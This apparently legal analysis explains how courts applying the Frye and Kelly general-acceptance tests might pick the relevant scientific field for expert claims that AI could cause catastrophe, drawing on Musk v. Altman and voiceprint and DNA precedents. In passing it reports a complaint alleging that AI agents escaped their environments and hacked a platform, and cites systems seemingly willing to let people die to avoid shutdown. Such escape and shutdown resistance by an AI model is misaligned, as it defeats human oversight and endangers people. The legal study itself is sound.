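# Whose acceptance counts? Finding the relevant scientific community for claims that AI could cause a catastrophe

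## The general acceptance test and why it needs a field

General acceptance is a standard that some American courts use to decide whether a jury may hear scientific evidence. Ordinary witnesses mostly tell the jury what they saw or heard, but expert witnesses may also offer opinions. Judges screen those opinions first, partly because jurors tend to trust people with impressive credentials. Under this standard, the judge excludes the testimony unless scientists in the relevant field broadly regard the method as reliable. The judge does not rule directly on whether the science is sound.

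If a witness offers to testify that AI could kill everyone, a court applying the general acceptance test has to decide whose acceptance counts. The candidates include the people who build AI systems, the people who try to keep those systems under control, professional forecasters and scholars of disaster, and these groups may disagree. An AI catastrophe claim is a claim that AI could cause, or has a stated chance of causing, mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Such claims have already come close to being heard by a jury. Before the 2026 trial in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI, an opposing lawyer objected that an expert's yearly risk figure of 1 to 3 percent had no scientific basis, Local News Matters reported. No known ruling settles which scientists a court should consult about these claims. Any answer has to be inferred from cases about other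 things, the first of which concerned a lie detector.

### Frye and the lie test

The standard comes from a murder appeal, the D.C. Circuit's *Frye v. United States* (1923). The defendant's lawyers had wanted the jury to hear from a scientist who had given him a "systolic blood pressure deception test". The theory was that telling the truth takes no effort, while lying takes a conscious effort that raises blood pressure. An examiner could supposedly tell a liar from a frightened but truthful person because the truthful person's pressure would start high and fall during questioning, while the liar's would rise as the questions got closer to what the liar was hiding. The trial judge refused to let the scientist testify, then refused the lawyers' offer of a live test in front of the jury.

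On appeal, the defense argued that courts should hear skilled witnesses on any subject that needs special study or experience. Under that rule, only the witness's own skill would have mattered. The appeals court also required the scientific principle behind the testimony to have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". The judges conceded that the point where a principle passes from the experimental stage to the demonstrable one is "difficult to define", but wrote that courts must begin to recognize its force as evidence somewhere "in this twilight zone". They found that the blood pressure test had not yet gained general acceptance among "physiological and psychological authorities", so they upheld the conviction.

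Those last words name a field, but the court quoted no physiologist or psychologist, reported no count of opinions, and gave no reason for picking those two disciplines. The judges probably chose them because the theory joined a claim about the emotions to a claim about blood pressure, and these are the sciences that study each. They could also have consulted the people who developed and ran deception tests, who would presumably have thought better of the tests. The court's rule depends on which field is chosen, but the court gave later judges no method for choosing it.

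### The three parts of the Kelly rule

California's version of the Frye test comes from *People v. Kelly* (1976), a state supreme court case about threatening telephone calls. Police taped two of the calls, taped the suspect, Robert Kelly, on another occasion, and sent copies to Lieutenant Ernest Nash of the Michigan State Police. Nash compared "voiceprints", machine-drawn graphs of a voice's timing, frequency and intensity, and concluded that the same person spoke on all the tapes. The trial court convicted Kelly of extortion. The state supreme court unanimously reversed because the prosecution had not shown that scientists generally accepted the technique.

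Under the Kelly rule, the party offering evidence from a new scientific technique must show three things:

1. The technique is reliable, which means that the relevant scientific community generally accepts it.
2. The witness who vouches for the technique has the qualifications to give an opinion on that subject.
3. Whoever used the technique followed correct scientific procedures in the particular case.

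The field matters most obviously to the first part, but it also matters to the second, because a witness who reports what a field accepts must be able to speak for that field. Nash, the only witness on the point, had trained under a pioneer of voiceprints and ran the police unit that used them. Nash testified that people who knew and used the technique considered it reliable. The court agreed with Kelly that this was not enough, and that Nash was not qualified to report the judgment of scholars and experts.

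The rule does not cover all expert testimony in California. In *Testing the Kelly test*, retired judge Curtis Karnow (2026) contrasts it with the state's default test, under which the judge decides whether an opinion is reliable and may admit a minority view. Which test governs testimony about AI catastrophe will depend on what the witness claims to know and the method used to reach that claim.

### What Daubert changed

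Most federal courts followed the Frye test until the US Supreme Court decided *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* in 1993. Two children with serious birth defects had sued the maker of Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug their mothers took during pregnancy. Their eight experts relied on test-tube and animal studies, the drug's chemical structure, and new analyses of older statistical studies. The lower courts excluded the testimony because the field did not generally accept such methods as proof of causation. The Supreme Court vacated that judgment, holding that the Federal Rules of Evidence, in effect since 1975, had displaced Frye because Rule 702, the rule on experts, did not mention general acceptance. A federal judge must now decide whether the testimony is relevant and rests on reliable methods. The Court suggested five factors, none of them decisive: whether the theory can be or has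 been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its error rate, the standards that control its use, and its general acceptance. The judge therefore has to understand the science well enough to assess it. Under Frye, a judge could more or less "count heads" in the field, according to the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter of the reference manual for federal judges.

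General acceptance therefore survives in federal court as one factor among several. Wide acceptance helps the party offering the evidence, and judges may be skeptical of a known technique with only minimal support. A federal judge may name a relevant scientific community and measure acceptance within it, but Daubert does not require this. Daubert also leaves more room for dissenters than Frye does. When the Bendectin case returned to the Ninth Circuit, the court said that experts who had done no research outside the litigation could still show, from some objective source, that they followed scientific method as "a recognized minority" of their field practices it. Under Frye, a witness whose method had only minority support would have a much harder time. But since a 2023 amendment, Rule 702 has stated expressly that the party offering the testimony must show it more likely than not meets the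 rule's requirements.

### Where general acceptance still decides

State courts write their own rules of evidence, and most have abandoned Frye. The District of Columbia, where the test began, dropped it in 2016, Florida in 2019 and Maryland in 2020. A 50-state survey in the New Jersey Supreme Court Committee on the Rules of Evidence's *2026 Mid-Cycle Report* (March 2026) lists six states as Frye jurisdictions. The survey covers mainly the text of each state's rules, so the cases below come from the National Civil Justice Institute's *State-by-State Compendium Standards of Evidence* (2024), which describes the law as of July 2023.

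| State | Where the test comes from | How far the written rule goes |
|---|---|---|
| California | *People v. Kelly* (1976) | The statute on expert opinion does not mention general acceptance |
| Illinois | *People v. Baynes* (1981), confirmed by Rule 702 | Covers a "new or novel" methodology or principle |
| Minnesota | *State v. Mack* (1980) and Rule 702 | Covers "novel scientific theory" |
| New York | *People v. Wesley* (1994) | The survey lists no written rule |
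| Pennsylvania | *Commonwealth v. Topa* (1977) and Rule 702 | Covers the expert's methodology, with no mention of novelty |
| Washington | Cases such as *Lakey v. Puget Sound Energy* (2013) | Follows the original federal rule, with no mention of general acceptance |

It is unclear whether North Dakota is a Frye state. The National Civil Justice Institute lists it as one based on a 1994 decision, but notes that in 2005 the state's highest court said it had never explicitly adopted Daubert. The 2026 survey records only that North Dakota's written rule follows the original federal text. A lawyer there would have to read the recent cases to find out which test applies.

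Some other states keep part of the test. In Utah, general acceptance by "the relevant expert community" is enough to satisfy the reliability rule, though a party may satisfy it in other ways. Alabama uses a Daubert-based standard for most scientific testimony but probably still applies Frye in some family, juvenile, probate and lesser criminal cases. Connecticut treats general acceptance as an important factor, and courts there usually inquire no further into a method that has it. So a dispute over the relevant field can matter outside the six states too. It matters less in federal courts inside them, because federal judges apply Rule 702.

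The written rules largely leave the judge to work out which field is relevant. Illinois copied Frye's phrase about the field in which a principle "belongs". Pennsylvania's rule refers to "the relevant field". Minnesota's requires acceptance in "the relevant scientific community" (Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes, *Rule 702. Testimony by Experts*).

### Why scientists get the deciding voice

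The usual reason for trusting a field over a judge comes from another voiceprint case, *United States v. Addison* (1974), which the Supreme Court of California quoted in *Kelly*. General acceptance gives the "determinative voice" to the people most qualified to assess a scientific method. The *Addison* court added that the test guarantees a reserve of experts who can examine the evidence critically, which protects both sides. The California court also reasoned that deferring to scientists should make rulings more uniform, because individual judges may disagree about a technique on which scientists largely agree. Above all, it valued the test for being conservative. New science can arrive in court with a "misleading aura of certainty", and the judges wanted a real obstacle to admitting it.

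Critics have long objected that the test keeps out relevant evidence. They also object that it leaves admissibility to scientists, without a judge directly addressing whether the evidence is reliable. A California court acknowledged this criticism in a passage that the forensic statistics center CSAFE reproduces. The state's supreme court has kept the test anyway, reasoning that it may be better to leave such questions to those best able to answer them.

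That defense assumes that the court already knows who those people are, and the other reasons depend just as heavily on the choice of field. If the field consists only of a technique's promoters, it contains no critics for the other side to call. Rulings may not be uniform either, since two judges could agree on the same survey results and still rule in opposite ways because one counted the people who build AI and the other counted the people who study its dangers. The test no longer enforces caution if a judge limits the field to believers, and it may become impossible to pass if a judge fills the field with people who have never examined the method.

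In Kelly, the court wrote that Frye assigns the question of general acceptance to the scientific community "from which the new method emerges". Read literally, this would favor a technique's inventors and their colleagues, yet the same opinion found a leading voiceprint practitioner's word insufficient. The phrase doesn't settle which community counts, so later courts have had to decide. Their choices can last, because under Kelly a published appellate decision that admits a technique may control later trials until someone shows that scientific opinion has changed. This suggests that the first appellate court to name a field for AI catastrophe claims could be choosing it for many later cases.

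Karnow raises the same difficulty about using AI output as evidence. Because the Kelly rule "outsources reliability to the scientific community", Karnow calls it critical to identify that community. If an AI system offers a medical opinion, the community could be the AI developers who know how such systems fail or the doctors who can judge whether the opinion is sound. Karnow thinks the doctors are probably the relevant community under Kelly, but finds the point unclear. For AI catastrophe there is no equivalent of the doctors, since no profession has experience of AI killing everyone.

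### Four candidates and the order of work

Four groups have a plausible claim to be the field, or part of it.

Machine learning researchers publish on AI systems or help build them, and survey researchers usually find them through the author lists of major conferences. The case for counting their acceptance is that they know the technology from working on it.

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend and stay under human control. Their case for being the relevant scientific community is that loss of control is the problem they study.

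Forecasters give probabilities for future events, and those with a proven record of accuracy are known as superforecasters. The argument for counting their acceptance is that a stated chance of catastrophe is a forecast, whatever else it may be.

Risk scholars are academics and policy researchers who study catastrophic or existential risk, safety engineering, or risk assessment. They claim that judging rare and severe dangers is a discipline of its own.

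Because these groups overlap, sorting witnesses by job title will not settle which community a court should count. Stuart Russell was the only expert Musk's side called on AI technology itself in *Musk v. Altman*. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* described him as both a computer science professor at Berkeley and a longtime AI safety researcher.

It is safest to choose the field before looking at the survey results. A judge who saw the results first could pick whichever group gave the answer they wanted, perhaps without noticing.

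1. State the claim. "AI could cause a catastrophe" and "AI has a stated chance of causing extinction by a certain date" are different assertions, and a field may accept the methods behind one and not the other.
2. Choose the field whose training and work equip it to judge that claim, and give reasons that do not depend on what its members happen to believe.
3. Measure acceptance in that field, through surveys, publications or testimony that represents more than the witness's own circle.
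4. Read the spread of answers. Experts who all give roughly the same probability and experts who range from almost zero to near certainty can produce the same average.
5. Decide whether the field generally accepts what the witness proposes to tell the jury. Unanimity is not necessary, but the party offering the testimony has to make the showing, and if it cannot, the testimony stays out.

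## Step one: stating exactly what has to be accepted

"AI could cause a catastrophe" is too loose a sentence to put to any field. It combines at least five claims.

| Claim | What it asserts | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Current AI systems sometimes act in unintended or dangerous ways | Observation |
| Control | Nobody has a reliable method for controlling much more capable systems | Judgment about the state of research |
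| Possibility | AI could cause a catastrophe | Judgment about how events might unfold |
| Number | The chance of a catastrophe is some figure, such as 10 percent by 2100 | Personal judgment or a technique, depending on how the witness got the figure |
| Method | The way of producing that figure is reliable | Evidence about the technique |

The behavior claim is the easiest to check. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their protected environments inside OpenAI and hacked an outside online platform. No court has tested this allegation from the San Francisco suit, but logs and eyewitnesses could settle it.

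Some observations need a scientific technique to interpret them. A police officer can see a driver's eyes jerk, but needs science to conclude that the jerking is a sign of drinking. California's Court of Appeal therefore treated the roadside eye test as a scientific technique that needed expert support, according to the Supreme Court of California's *People v. Leahy*. By the same reasoning, a log can be enough to show that an agent left its test environment, but a witness who says that a laboratory test measures an AI model's tendency to deceive is relying on the test as a scientific technique.

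The behavior claim also doesn't establish the others. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). So a witness who argues from today's incidents to a catastrophe is talking about future systems, and needs the control claim. That claim is a judgment, by someone who knows the research, that no solution exists yet. A colleague could agree and still expect researchers to find one in time.

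The possibility claim is weak, so it is easy to accept. Axios reported that Yann LeCun, a well-known skeptic, told interviewers that AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, which is still not a flat denial. The main disagreement is over the number claim, which can be made without digits. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) describes a New York City Council hearing in October 2026 where former AI company insiders warned about losing control of AI. "More likely than not" means a chance above 50 percent. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk was, which doesn't contradict the possibility claim but doesn't support any number either.

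### Methods and conclusions

A court applying the general acceptance test looks more at how a witness reached a conclusion than at the conclusion itself. In *Frye*, the judges wanted to know whether scientists accepted the principle behind the blood pressure test, not whether psychologists thought the defendant was lying. A witness can therefore testify to a conclusion that most colleagues reject if the method is accepted. Most of a field can also share a witness's conclusion without trusting anyone's method of reaching it.

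Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, has put the chance of AI doom at 10 to 20 percent, yet he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making "a wild guess" from "gut feeling", according to Axios. A field of researchers who all shared his views would accept the number claim and reject the method claim. Surveys that ask researchers for an extinction probability, meaning their stated chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, record only their conclusions. Even if every researcher gave the same figure, a judge would not know whether they considered it reliable.

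The control and possibility claims have no machine or formula behind them, so a field can only accept a principle, such as the principle that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. The witness would then have to show that the field accepts it and that each step from the principle to a catastrophe follows.

### When the Kelly rule applies

In California, the choice of field is decisive only if the Kelly rule covers the testimony, and the rule covers only new scientific techniques. The state's supreme court explained this limit in *People v. Stoll* (1989). Prosecutors had charged four people with sexually abusing children. Two of them wanted the jury to hear from a psychologist, Roger Mitchell, who had given one of them, Margie Grafton, two standard personality tests and interviewed her for two hours. Mitchell's opinion was that Grafton had a normal personality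 and was unlikely to have committed the crimes. The trial judge excluded the testimony because the defense had not shown that scientists generally accepted a "profile" of a child molester. By five votes to two, the supreme court held that the Kelly rule did not apply and reversed both convictions.

The majority conceded that the definition of a new scientific technique was unclear, so it worked from the rule's purpose, which is to protect jurors from methods that seem more certain than they are. It found that the rule had covered testimony based on a technique, process or theory that was new to science and, even more so, to the law, and that also seemed to supply a definitive truth the expert only had to recognize and pass on. Machines are the obvious case, but the court had also applied the rule to a witness's testimony after hypnosis. Mitchell's main test dated from 1943, and Mitchell openly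 described the final opinion as partly a subjective judgment.

The rule does not normally apply to an expert's personal opinion, because jurors know that people make mistakes and can discount what they hear. The court noted that it had never applied the rule to medical experts, even to psychiatrists predicting whether someone would be dangerous.

Chief Justice Lucas, dissenting, thought that an opinion resting largely on test results should be treated like polygraphs and voiceprints. The majority did not exempt every psychological test. According to *People v. Ruiz*, it distinguished the written questionnaires from an electronic device that records a physical response, which was a new scientific technique and so fell under the rule.

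Testimony outside the Kelly rule still has to satisfy the judge. In *Sargon v. USC*, the Supreme Court of California (2012) held that a trial judge should exclude an expert opinion if it relies on the wrong type of material, if the material does not support the reasoning, or if the opinion is speculative. Sargon, a small maker of dental implants, had sued the University of Southern California over a clinical study of its product. Its expert on lost profits assumed that more innovative companies win larger market shares. Jurors would decide which industry leader Sargon resembled in innovation, then assign it a matching market share of between 3.75 and 20 percent, although its actual share had been about half of one percent.

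The trial judge found no rational standard by which jurors could choose among those figures, and excluded the testimony. The supreme court agreed, repeating an older warning about figures that convey "a delusive impression of exactness" where jurors' common sense is little help. That warning seems to apply to an estimated probability of extinction at least as well as to an estimate of lost profits. If one witness says 5 percent and another says 25, jurors need some basis for choosing between them.

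*Sargon* also protects experts who are uncertain or outnumbered. The judge may not choose between competing opinions or resolve a scientific controversy, and should not call an opinion speculative just because the expert can't be sure. Expert witnesses must work as rigorously in court as experts in their field normally do, so the field still matters a little, but nobody has to show that the field accepts the method. The court added that its decision did not change the Kelly rule for new scientific techniques.

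### Is an extinction probability an opinion or a technique?

A lawyer who wants the jury to hear an extinction probability could try to avoid the Kelly rule by calling the figure the witness's personal opinion. *Stoll* gives good support to this argument. If psychiatrists can predict a patient's future dangerousness without a showing of general acceptance, a computer scientist can arguably predict AI's. Hinton's remark about gut feeling also helps, as does Stuart Russell's deposition of December 2, 2025, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. Russell did not know where the economist Daron Acemoglu's figure of 25 percent came from, other than that it was Acemoglu's "best guess" in light of everything he understood. Jurors know what a guess is, and the other side can cross-examine the witness about it and call an expert who gives a lower estimate.

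The reply is that many of these figures come from a procedure. Someone selects the experts, words the question, collects the answers and combines them, perhaps giving more weight to people with a record of accuracy. The expert on the stand may have done none of this and may only be recognizing a result and relaying it, which is close to how the *Stoll* majority described the testimony that the Kelly rule covers. The rule can apply even though the procedure works on people's beliefs and not on blood or sound, since the court had already applied it to hypnosis.

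No known ruling settles the question, but the answer probably depends on what the witness did. A witness who says "after forty years in this field, I think the danger is serious, perhaps one in ten" resembles Mitchell, while one who presents the median of a structured panel as the probability of extinction looks much more like a witness reporting a test result. The second witness could answer that asking experts for their opinions is an old practice, like the personality tests in *Stoll*. The opponent would reply that using it to estimate the chance of something that has never happened is new.

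The personal-opinion argument also has a drawback. The more a lawyer stresses that the figure is only a guess, the easier it becomes to keep out under *Sargon*, which treats guess and conjecture as grounds for excluding an opinion. A witness who avoids that problem by describing a careful method makes the Kelly rule more likely to apply. If the case can do without the figure, dropping it may be the best option.

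### The objection to Stuart Russell

A federal judge in Oakland faced several of these claims in *Musk v. Altman*. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit, accused its leaders of betraying that mission by turning it into a profit-making business. His lawyers offered Russell as an expert on AI safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* reports that OpenAI's lawyers asked the judge to exclude the testimony, calling Russell a "prominent AI doomer" and his views speculative and alarmist. Critics accused the company of hypocrisy because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the same 2023 statement as Russell, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The statement makes it harder for a lawyer to call the possibility claim alarmist, but it doesn't support any particular number for the risk.

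At a hearing on March 13, 2026, OpenAI's lawyers did not dispute Russell's credentials, but argued that his opinions were personal views with too little scientific authority behind them. In a California court, that complaint might have helped Russell avoid the Kelly rule. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said she would probably allow the testimony, so OpenAI's lawyer asked her at least to bar any talk of existential risk. He attacked the yearly figure of 1 to 3 percent, which he said Russell had applied to a ten-year period, and added that jurors might start to worry about themselves and their families. Musk's lawyers gave no number and said they were citing industry leaders' estimates only to show that a risk existed, Local News Matters reported.

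So OpenAI was attacking the number claim while Musk's side was defending the possibility claim. The yearly figure may not have been Russell's own work, and could be the industry leaders' estimates spread over a decade. A risk of 1 to 3 percent a year adds up to roughly 10 to 26 percent over ten years, very close to the 10 to 25 percent that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given for a catastrophic outcome.

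### The ruling of March 25

Gonzalez Rogers ruled twelve days later in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). OpenAI had objected to all four of Russell's opinions as irrelevant and unfairly prejudicial, and raised further objections to the last two.

| Russell's opinion | Further objection | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | None | Admitted |
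| Without investment and progress in understanding and controlling AI, it presents substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction | None | Admitted |
| Despite the dangers, AI developers and governments have powerful incentives to build artificial general intelligence | Rests on Russell's say-so and an anonymous news article | Admitted |
| If not adequately addressed, AI's risks could become potentially catastrophic | Speculative and unreliable | Excluded |

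The judge found Russell qualified because he had studied AI for nearly fifty years and had many publications, some of them on safety. She held that AI's power and potential risks bore directly on Musk's theory of the case, even though Russell had no opinion about OpenAI's own safety practices. She also saw no unfair prejudice, since Musk was running a for-profit AI company too. For his opinion about incentives, she relied on Russell's experience, including policy work on AI safety, and on evidence of massive private investment in AI. California's high court was stricter in *Kelly*, where it found that Lieutenant Nash's experience with voiceprints did not qualify him to report what scientists accepted.

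The opinion about catastrophe contained no number, but Russell had supported it with other people's probabilities of human extinction. OpenAI called these unsourced hearsay (statements made outside court and offered as true) that Russell had not analyzed. Musk's side confirmed at the March hearing that Russell did not adopt the figures as his own. This meant he could not rely on them, because an expert may not act as a mere "conduit" for what other people have said. The judge also applied Rule 403, which lets a court exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. She found that the danger did outweigh the value to the extent that the opinion relied on "unsupported assertions of such probabilities".

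Her reasons leave open whether a version without any borrowed numbers could have survived. Russell might have had enough evidence for one. In the deposition, a lawyer asked for a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on extinction risk. Russell said this was very difficult, partly because nobody understands how these systems work, and pointed instead to "qualitative evidence", such as systems that seemed willing to let people die to avoid being switched off, PC Gamer reported. That evidence concerns the behavior and control claims. Russell also said that people would accept a risk closer to 1 in 100 million a year, but AI researchers have no special authority over what level of risk is tolerable.

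The ruling rested only on federal law, namely Rule 702, the hearsay rules and Rule 403. Gonzalez Rogers did not decide whether any field generally accepts Russell's views or anyone's method of estimating extinction risk, and did not say which field she would have consulted. Lawyers can cite the decision as an example of how a judge reacted to borrowed probabilities, but not as a holding about general acceptance.

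### What the jury heard

The argument resumed on April 30, before Russell took the stand. OpenAI renewed its objection, and the judge said that Russell could not discuss any catastrophic or extinction event, according to Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman*. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo protested that the jury should hear about "scientifically accepted" risks, and that many experts around the world shared this view. Molo came close to arguing from general acceptance, but he did not name a field or say which of the five claims the experts accepted. Gonzalez Rogers answered that Russell could testify to the risks she had found credible. She said the trial was about a charitable trust, although a federal court might one day hold a trial on AI's dangers. Both remarks appear in NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026).

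Russell testified on Monday, May 4, and told jurors about cybersecurity threats, systems that don't pursue the goals their makers intended, and a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety", according to eWeek. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that equals or surpasses people at most tasks. Russell also listed racial and gender discrimination, job losses, misinformation and chatbot users who develop psychosis. Russell's strongest warning was that the "winner take all" contest to build AGI was itself threatening humanity, which was about as far as the judge's limits allowed the testimony to go. These details come from an Associated Press story that SecurityWeek published as *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*.

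The jurors heard the blunt version anyway, because Musk had already told them that AI "could also kill everyone" while explaining why he wanted a nonprofit lab, NTD reported. He was testifying about his own motives, so nobody had to show that the prediction was scientific.

### A template for the claim

The opinion that Gonzalez Rogers excluded would have been hard to put to a field even without the borrowed numbers. Russell's summary was that AI's risks, if "not adequately addressed", could become "potentially catastrophic". Almost anyone could agree, since any risk that does turn into a catastrophe was presumably not addressed adequately. "Could" and "potentially" then hedge the same point twice, and "catastrophic" has no definition. A usable claim has fewer places to hide:

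> [Kind of AI system], built or used under [conditions], [could cause / has an N percent chance of causing] [defined harm] by [date], according to [method or principle].

The claim should name a kind of system specific enough to separate today's products from future ones. The conditions should be ones an outsider could check, such as "without a tested way to shut it down". The harm needs a threshold, because a field may answer differently about a million deaths, human extinction and a permanent loss of control. The date matters most when the claim includes a probability, since 10 percent by 2030 and 10 percent by 2100 are very different predictions. The lawyer then asks the field about whatever fills the last blank.

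- **Control:** "No published method reliably keeps an AI system under human control once it outperforms human experts at most tasks." The question is whether people in the field broadly accept that statement as a description of current research.
- **Possibility:** "An AI system that outperforms human experts at most tasks, used without a tested way to shut it down, could cause human extinction by 2100, because a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to resist being shut down." The question is whether they accept the principle after "because", and whether they think the conclusion follows from it.
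- **Number and method:** "AI has a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, according to the median answer of a panel of experts." The question is whether they regard the median answer of such a panel as a reliable way to estimate the chance of an unprecedented event. It is better to ask this without revealing the 10 percent, so that people who dislike the figure don't mark down the method.

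A witness who can fill the last blank only with "my experience" is offering a personal opinion. In California, the lawyer should then prepare to argue about *Sargon* and may never need to choose a field.

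## Step two: how courts have drawn the field

A lawyer whose witness relies on a method has to identify the relevant field, and no statute lists who belongs to it. Judges have decided this case by case, often in a paragraph or two of a ruling about something else, and they have not always agreed. The most useful decisions concern voices, DNA, guns, injured infants and sex offenders.

### Voice identification and the people who use a technique

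Courts in several states judged voiceprint identification on much the same evidence but defined the relevant scientific community differently.

Lieutenant Nash, the only witness on acceptance in *Kelly*, admitted that the people working with voiceprints were mainly examiners connected with government agencies. The Supreme Court of California doubted that any single witness could speak for a whole scientific community, and wanted to hear from scientists themselves. It also thought Nash might be too committed to voiceprints to describe the opposition fairly, because he had founded or joined four organizations that promoted them and had "virtually built his career on the reliability of the technique".

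The court said a judge would ideally hear from "a typical cross-section of the scientific community", including people who oppose or question the technique. An earlier voiceprint case, the California Court of Appeal's *People v. King* from 1968, came closer to this ideal. The main prosecution witness, Lawrence Kersta, an engineer who had pioneered voiceprints, claimed they were as infallible as fingerprints. All seven defense witnesses on the subject disagreed, including a colleague who had monitored his work at Bell Telephone Laboratories. The *King* judges reasoned that understanding speech takes anatomy, physiology, physics, psychology and linguistics, so Kersta's engineering skill did not qualify him to vouch for the method.

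The *Kelly* court did accept that it may be enough to show acceptance among the scientists most familiar with a technique, citing a 1958 California decision about a test for narcotics use. California courts can therefore define the field narrowly, but its members should ordinarily be scientists and not just operators.

Two years later, in *Reed v. State* (1978), Maryland's highest court had to decide whether a trial judge had defined the field too narrowly. A rape victim had recorded seven calls from a man who said he was her attacker, and a Michigan police examiner matched the defendant's voice to four of them. The trial judge admitted this evidence after limiting the field to people who had used voiceprints or experimented with them. The judge conceded that in the broader community of speech and hearing scientists "there probably is not acceptance".

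The testimony in *Reed* shows how much depended on that limit.

| Who was in the group | In favor | Opposed | Who reported the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who had used voiceprints to identify speakers | At least 15 | About 5 | Oscar Tosi, the main prosecution expert |
| People who had experimented or published but did not do the work professionally | 4 or 5 | 5 | Oscar Tosi |
| Members of the speech section of the Acoustical Society of America, voting at a meeting | 0 | 42 | Donald Baker, a defense expert |

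Tosi left six other critics out of his totals on the ground that they had not worked in voice identification. A committee of the Acoustical Society had asked the six to evaluate voiceprints, and they had reported in 1970 and again in 1973 that the evidence was not enough to show how reliable the method was in practice.

Judge Eldridge, writing for the majority, rejected the trial judge's limit. The field, he wrote, generally includes the people "whose scientific background and training" equip them to understand and judge the process. Speech and hearing scientists could assess other people's voiceprint experiments without running any of their own. Eldridge reasoned that the Frye test would lose its purpose if a court could ignore the informed opposition of a large part of the scientific community.

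The Massachusetts high court had ruled the other way in *Commonwealth v. Lykus* (1975), admitting voiceprints because it gave more weight to experts with "direct and empirical experience" than to critics elsewhere in acoustics. People who have spent years with a technique do know things about it that outsiders don't. But experienced researchers don't always support the technique. Henry Hollien, a defense expert in *Reed*, had conducted or directed about six major studies using voiceprints and concluded that they had failed. A count of a technique's users leaves out researchers who dropped it because it didn't work.

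When a field is drawn too narrowly, it ends up including mainly people who already accept its methods. For example, people who think lie detection is nonsense rarely become polygraph examiners, so a poll of examiners would probably find wide acceptance whether or not the polygraph worked.

### One claim, several fields

DNA evidence raised a different problem because it combines two claims. The first is that the crime scene sample and the suspect's sample share the same genetic markers, a laboratory question that molecular biologists can answer. The second is about how rare that set of markers is, which the jury also needs to know.

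Analysts calculated the rarity of a DNA profile with the product rule, which multiplies the frequencies of the separate markers. If three markers each occur in one person in ten, the rule gives one in a thousand for all three. This is only right if the markers are independent, and they may not be if people tend to have children within their own ethnic group. Population geneticists have special knowledge of this that molecular biologists lack.

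In *People v. Soto* (1999), the California Supreme Court treated population geneticists as the relevant community for the product rule and found that they generally accepted it. An appeals court had found in *People v. Barney* (1992) that they did not. Between the two rulings, a prosecutor could have had a sound laboratory match and still been unable to tell a California jury how rare the matching DNA profile was.

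The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Nieves* (2025) took the idea further. Prosecutors in two cases wanted a doctor to testify that an infant's injuries (bleeding around the brain, bleeding in the retinas and brain dysfunction) could only have come from shaking. Many doctors accept that shaking alone can cause these injuries. The court held that biomechanical engineers, who study the forces acting on the body, were also a relevant community, and that the State had to show acceptance in both. Its reason was historical. The diagnosis grew out of a 1968 study of whiplash in car accidents, so it had rested on claims about force from the beginning. The State had not shown that engineers accepted those claims, and no test in evidence supported the idea that a person can shake a baby hard enough. The testimony stayed out. (New Jersey had dropped Frye for criminal cases in 2023, but the old test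 still governed these two.)

Justice Wainer Apter, the only dissenter, objected that the majority had let individual engineers veto a medical diagnosis that every major medical society endorses and every other state admits. The objection has force because each added field is another group the proponent must persuade, so a judge who disliked a claim could exclude it by finding one more discipline relevant. The danger is smaller if each field has to accept only the step it is trained to judge. Engineers would then judge whether shaking can produce a given force, and doctors would judge what that force does to an infant's brain.

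An extinction probability could be split in the same way. One part concerns how AI systems behave, another concerns how people and institutions would respond, and a third is the arithmetic that turns a set of opinions into a percentage. One profession is unlikely to be the best judge of all three.

### DNA software and self-validation

Self-validation occurs when the only people vouching for a method are those whose work or income depends on its acceptance. Chief Judge Kaye of New York warned against the "pitfalls of self-validation by a small group" in *People v. Wesley* (1994), when commercial laboratories were developing DNA tests in secret. Partly in response to such concerns, New York later set up a Commission on Forensic Science with a subcommittee of DNA experts. The main dispute in two later cases was whether that subcommittee's approval solved the problem.

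*People v Williams* (2020), decided by the New York Court of Appeals, concerned a gun with DNA from at least two people on it. Standard testing could not link the defendant to the gun, so the city medical examiner's office used two less common methods. One copied tiny traces of DNA through 31 cycles instead of the standard 28. The other was the Forensic Statistical Tool, a program the office had written to calculate how strongly a mixture pointed to a particular person. By its calculation, the mixture was millions of times more likely to contain the defendant's DNA and one stranger's than the DNA of two strangers.

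The defense asked for a hearing on whether scientists accepted these methods, and the trial judge refused. For the software, the judge relied on the state subcommittee's approval, calling the subcommittee "a distinguished cross-section of the scientific community". The New York Court of Appeals disagreed. Only the office had developed and used the program, and the court called this "an invitation to bias". The office had also not shared the program with outsiders who might have found fault with it. The subcommittee's approval could count as some evidence of acceptance, but on its own it was an "insular endorsement". The software needed support from "those with no professional interest in its acceptance".

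Prosecutors had also argued that the program merely combined mathematical methods that scientists already accepted. The judges agreed that this might be true but still wanted the wider scientific community to scrutinize the combination. A catastrophe argument built from individually accepted principles is likely to meet the same objection.

Courts can also validate one another's decisions. By the time the trial judge in *Williams* reconsidered the copying method, about ten New York trial decisions supported it. They all traced back to a single 2010 ruling, which had relied heavily on the office's own internal work. The appeals judges refused to treat the repetition as evidence of acceptance.

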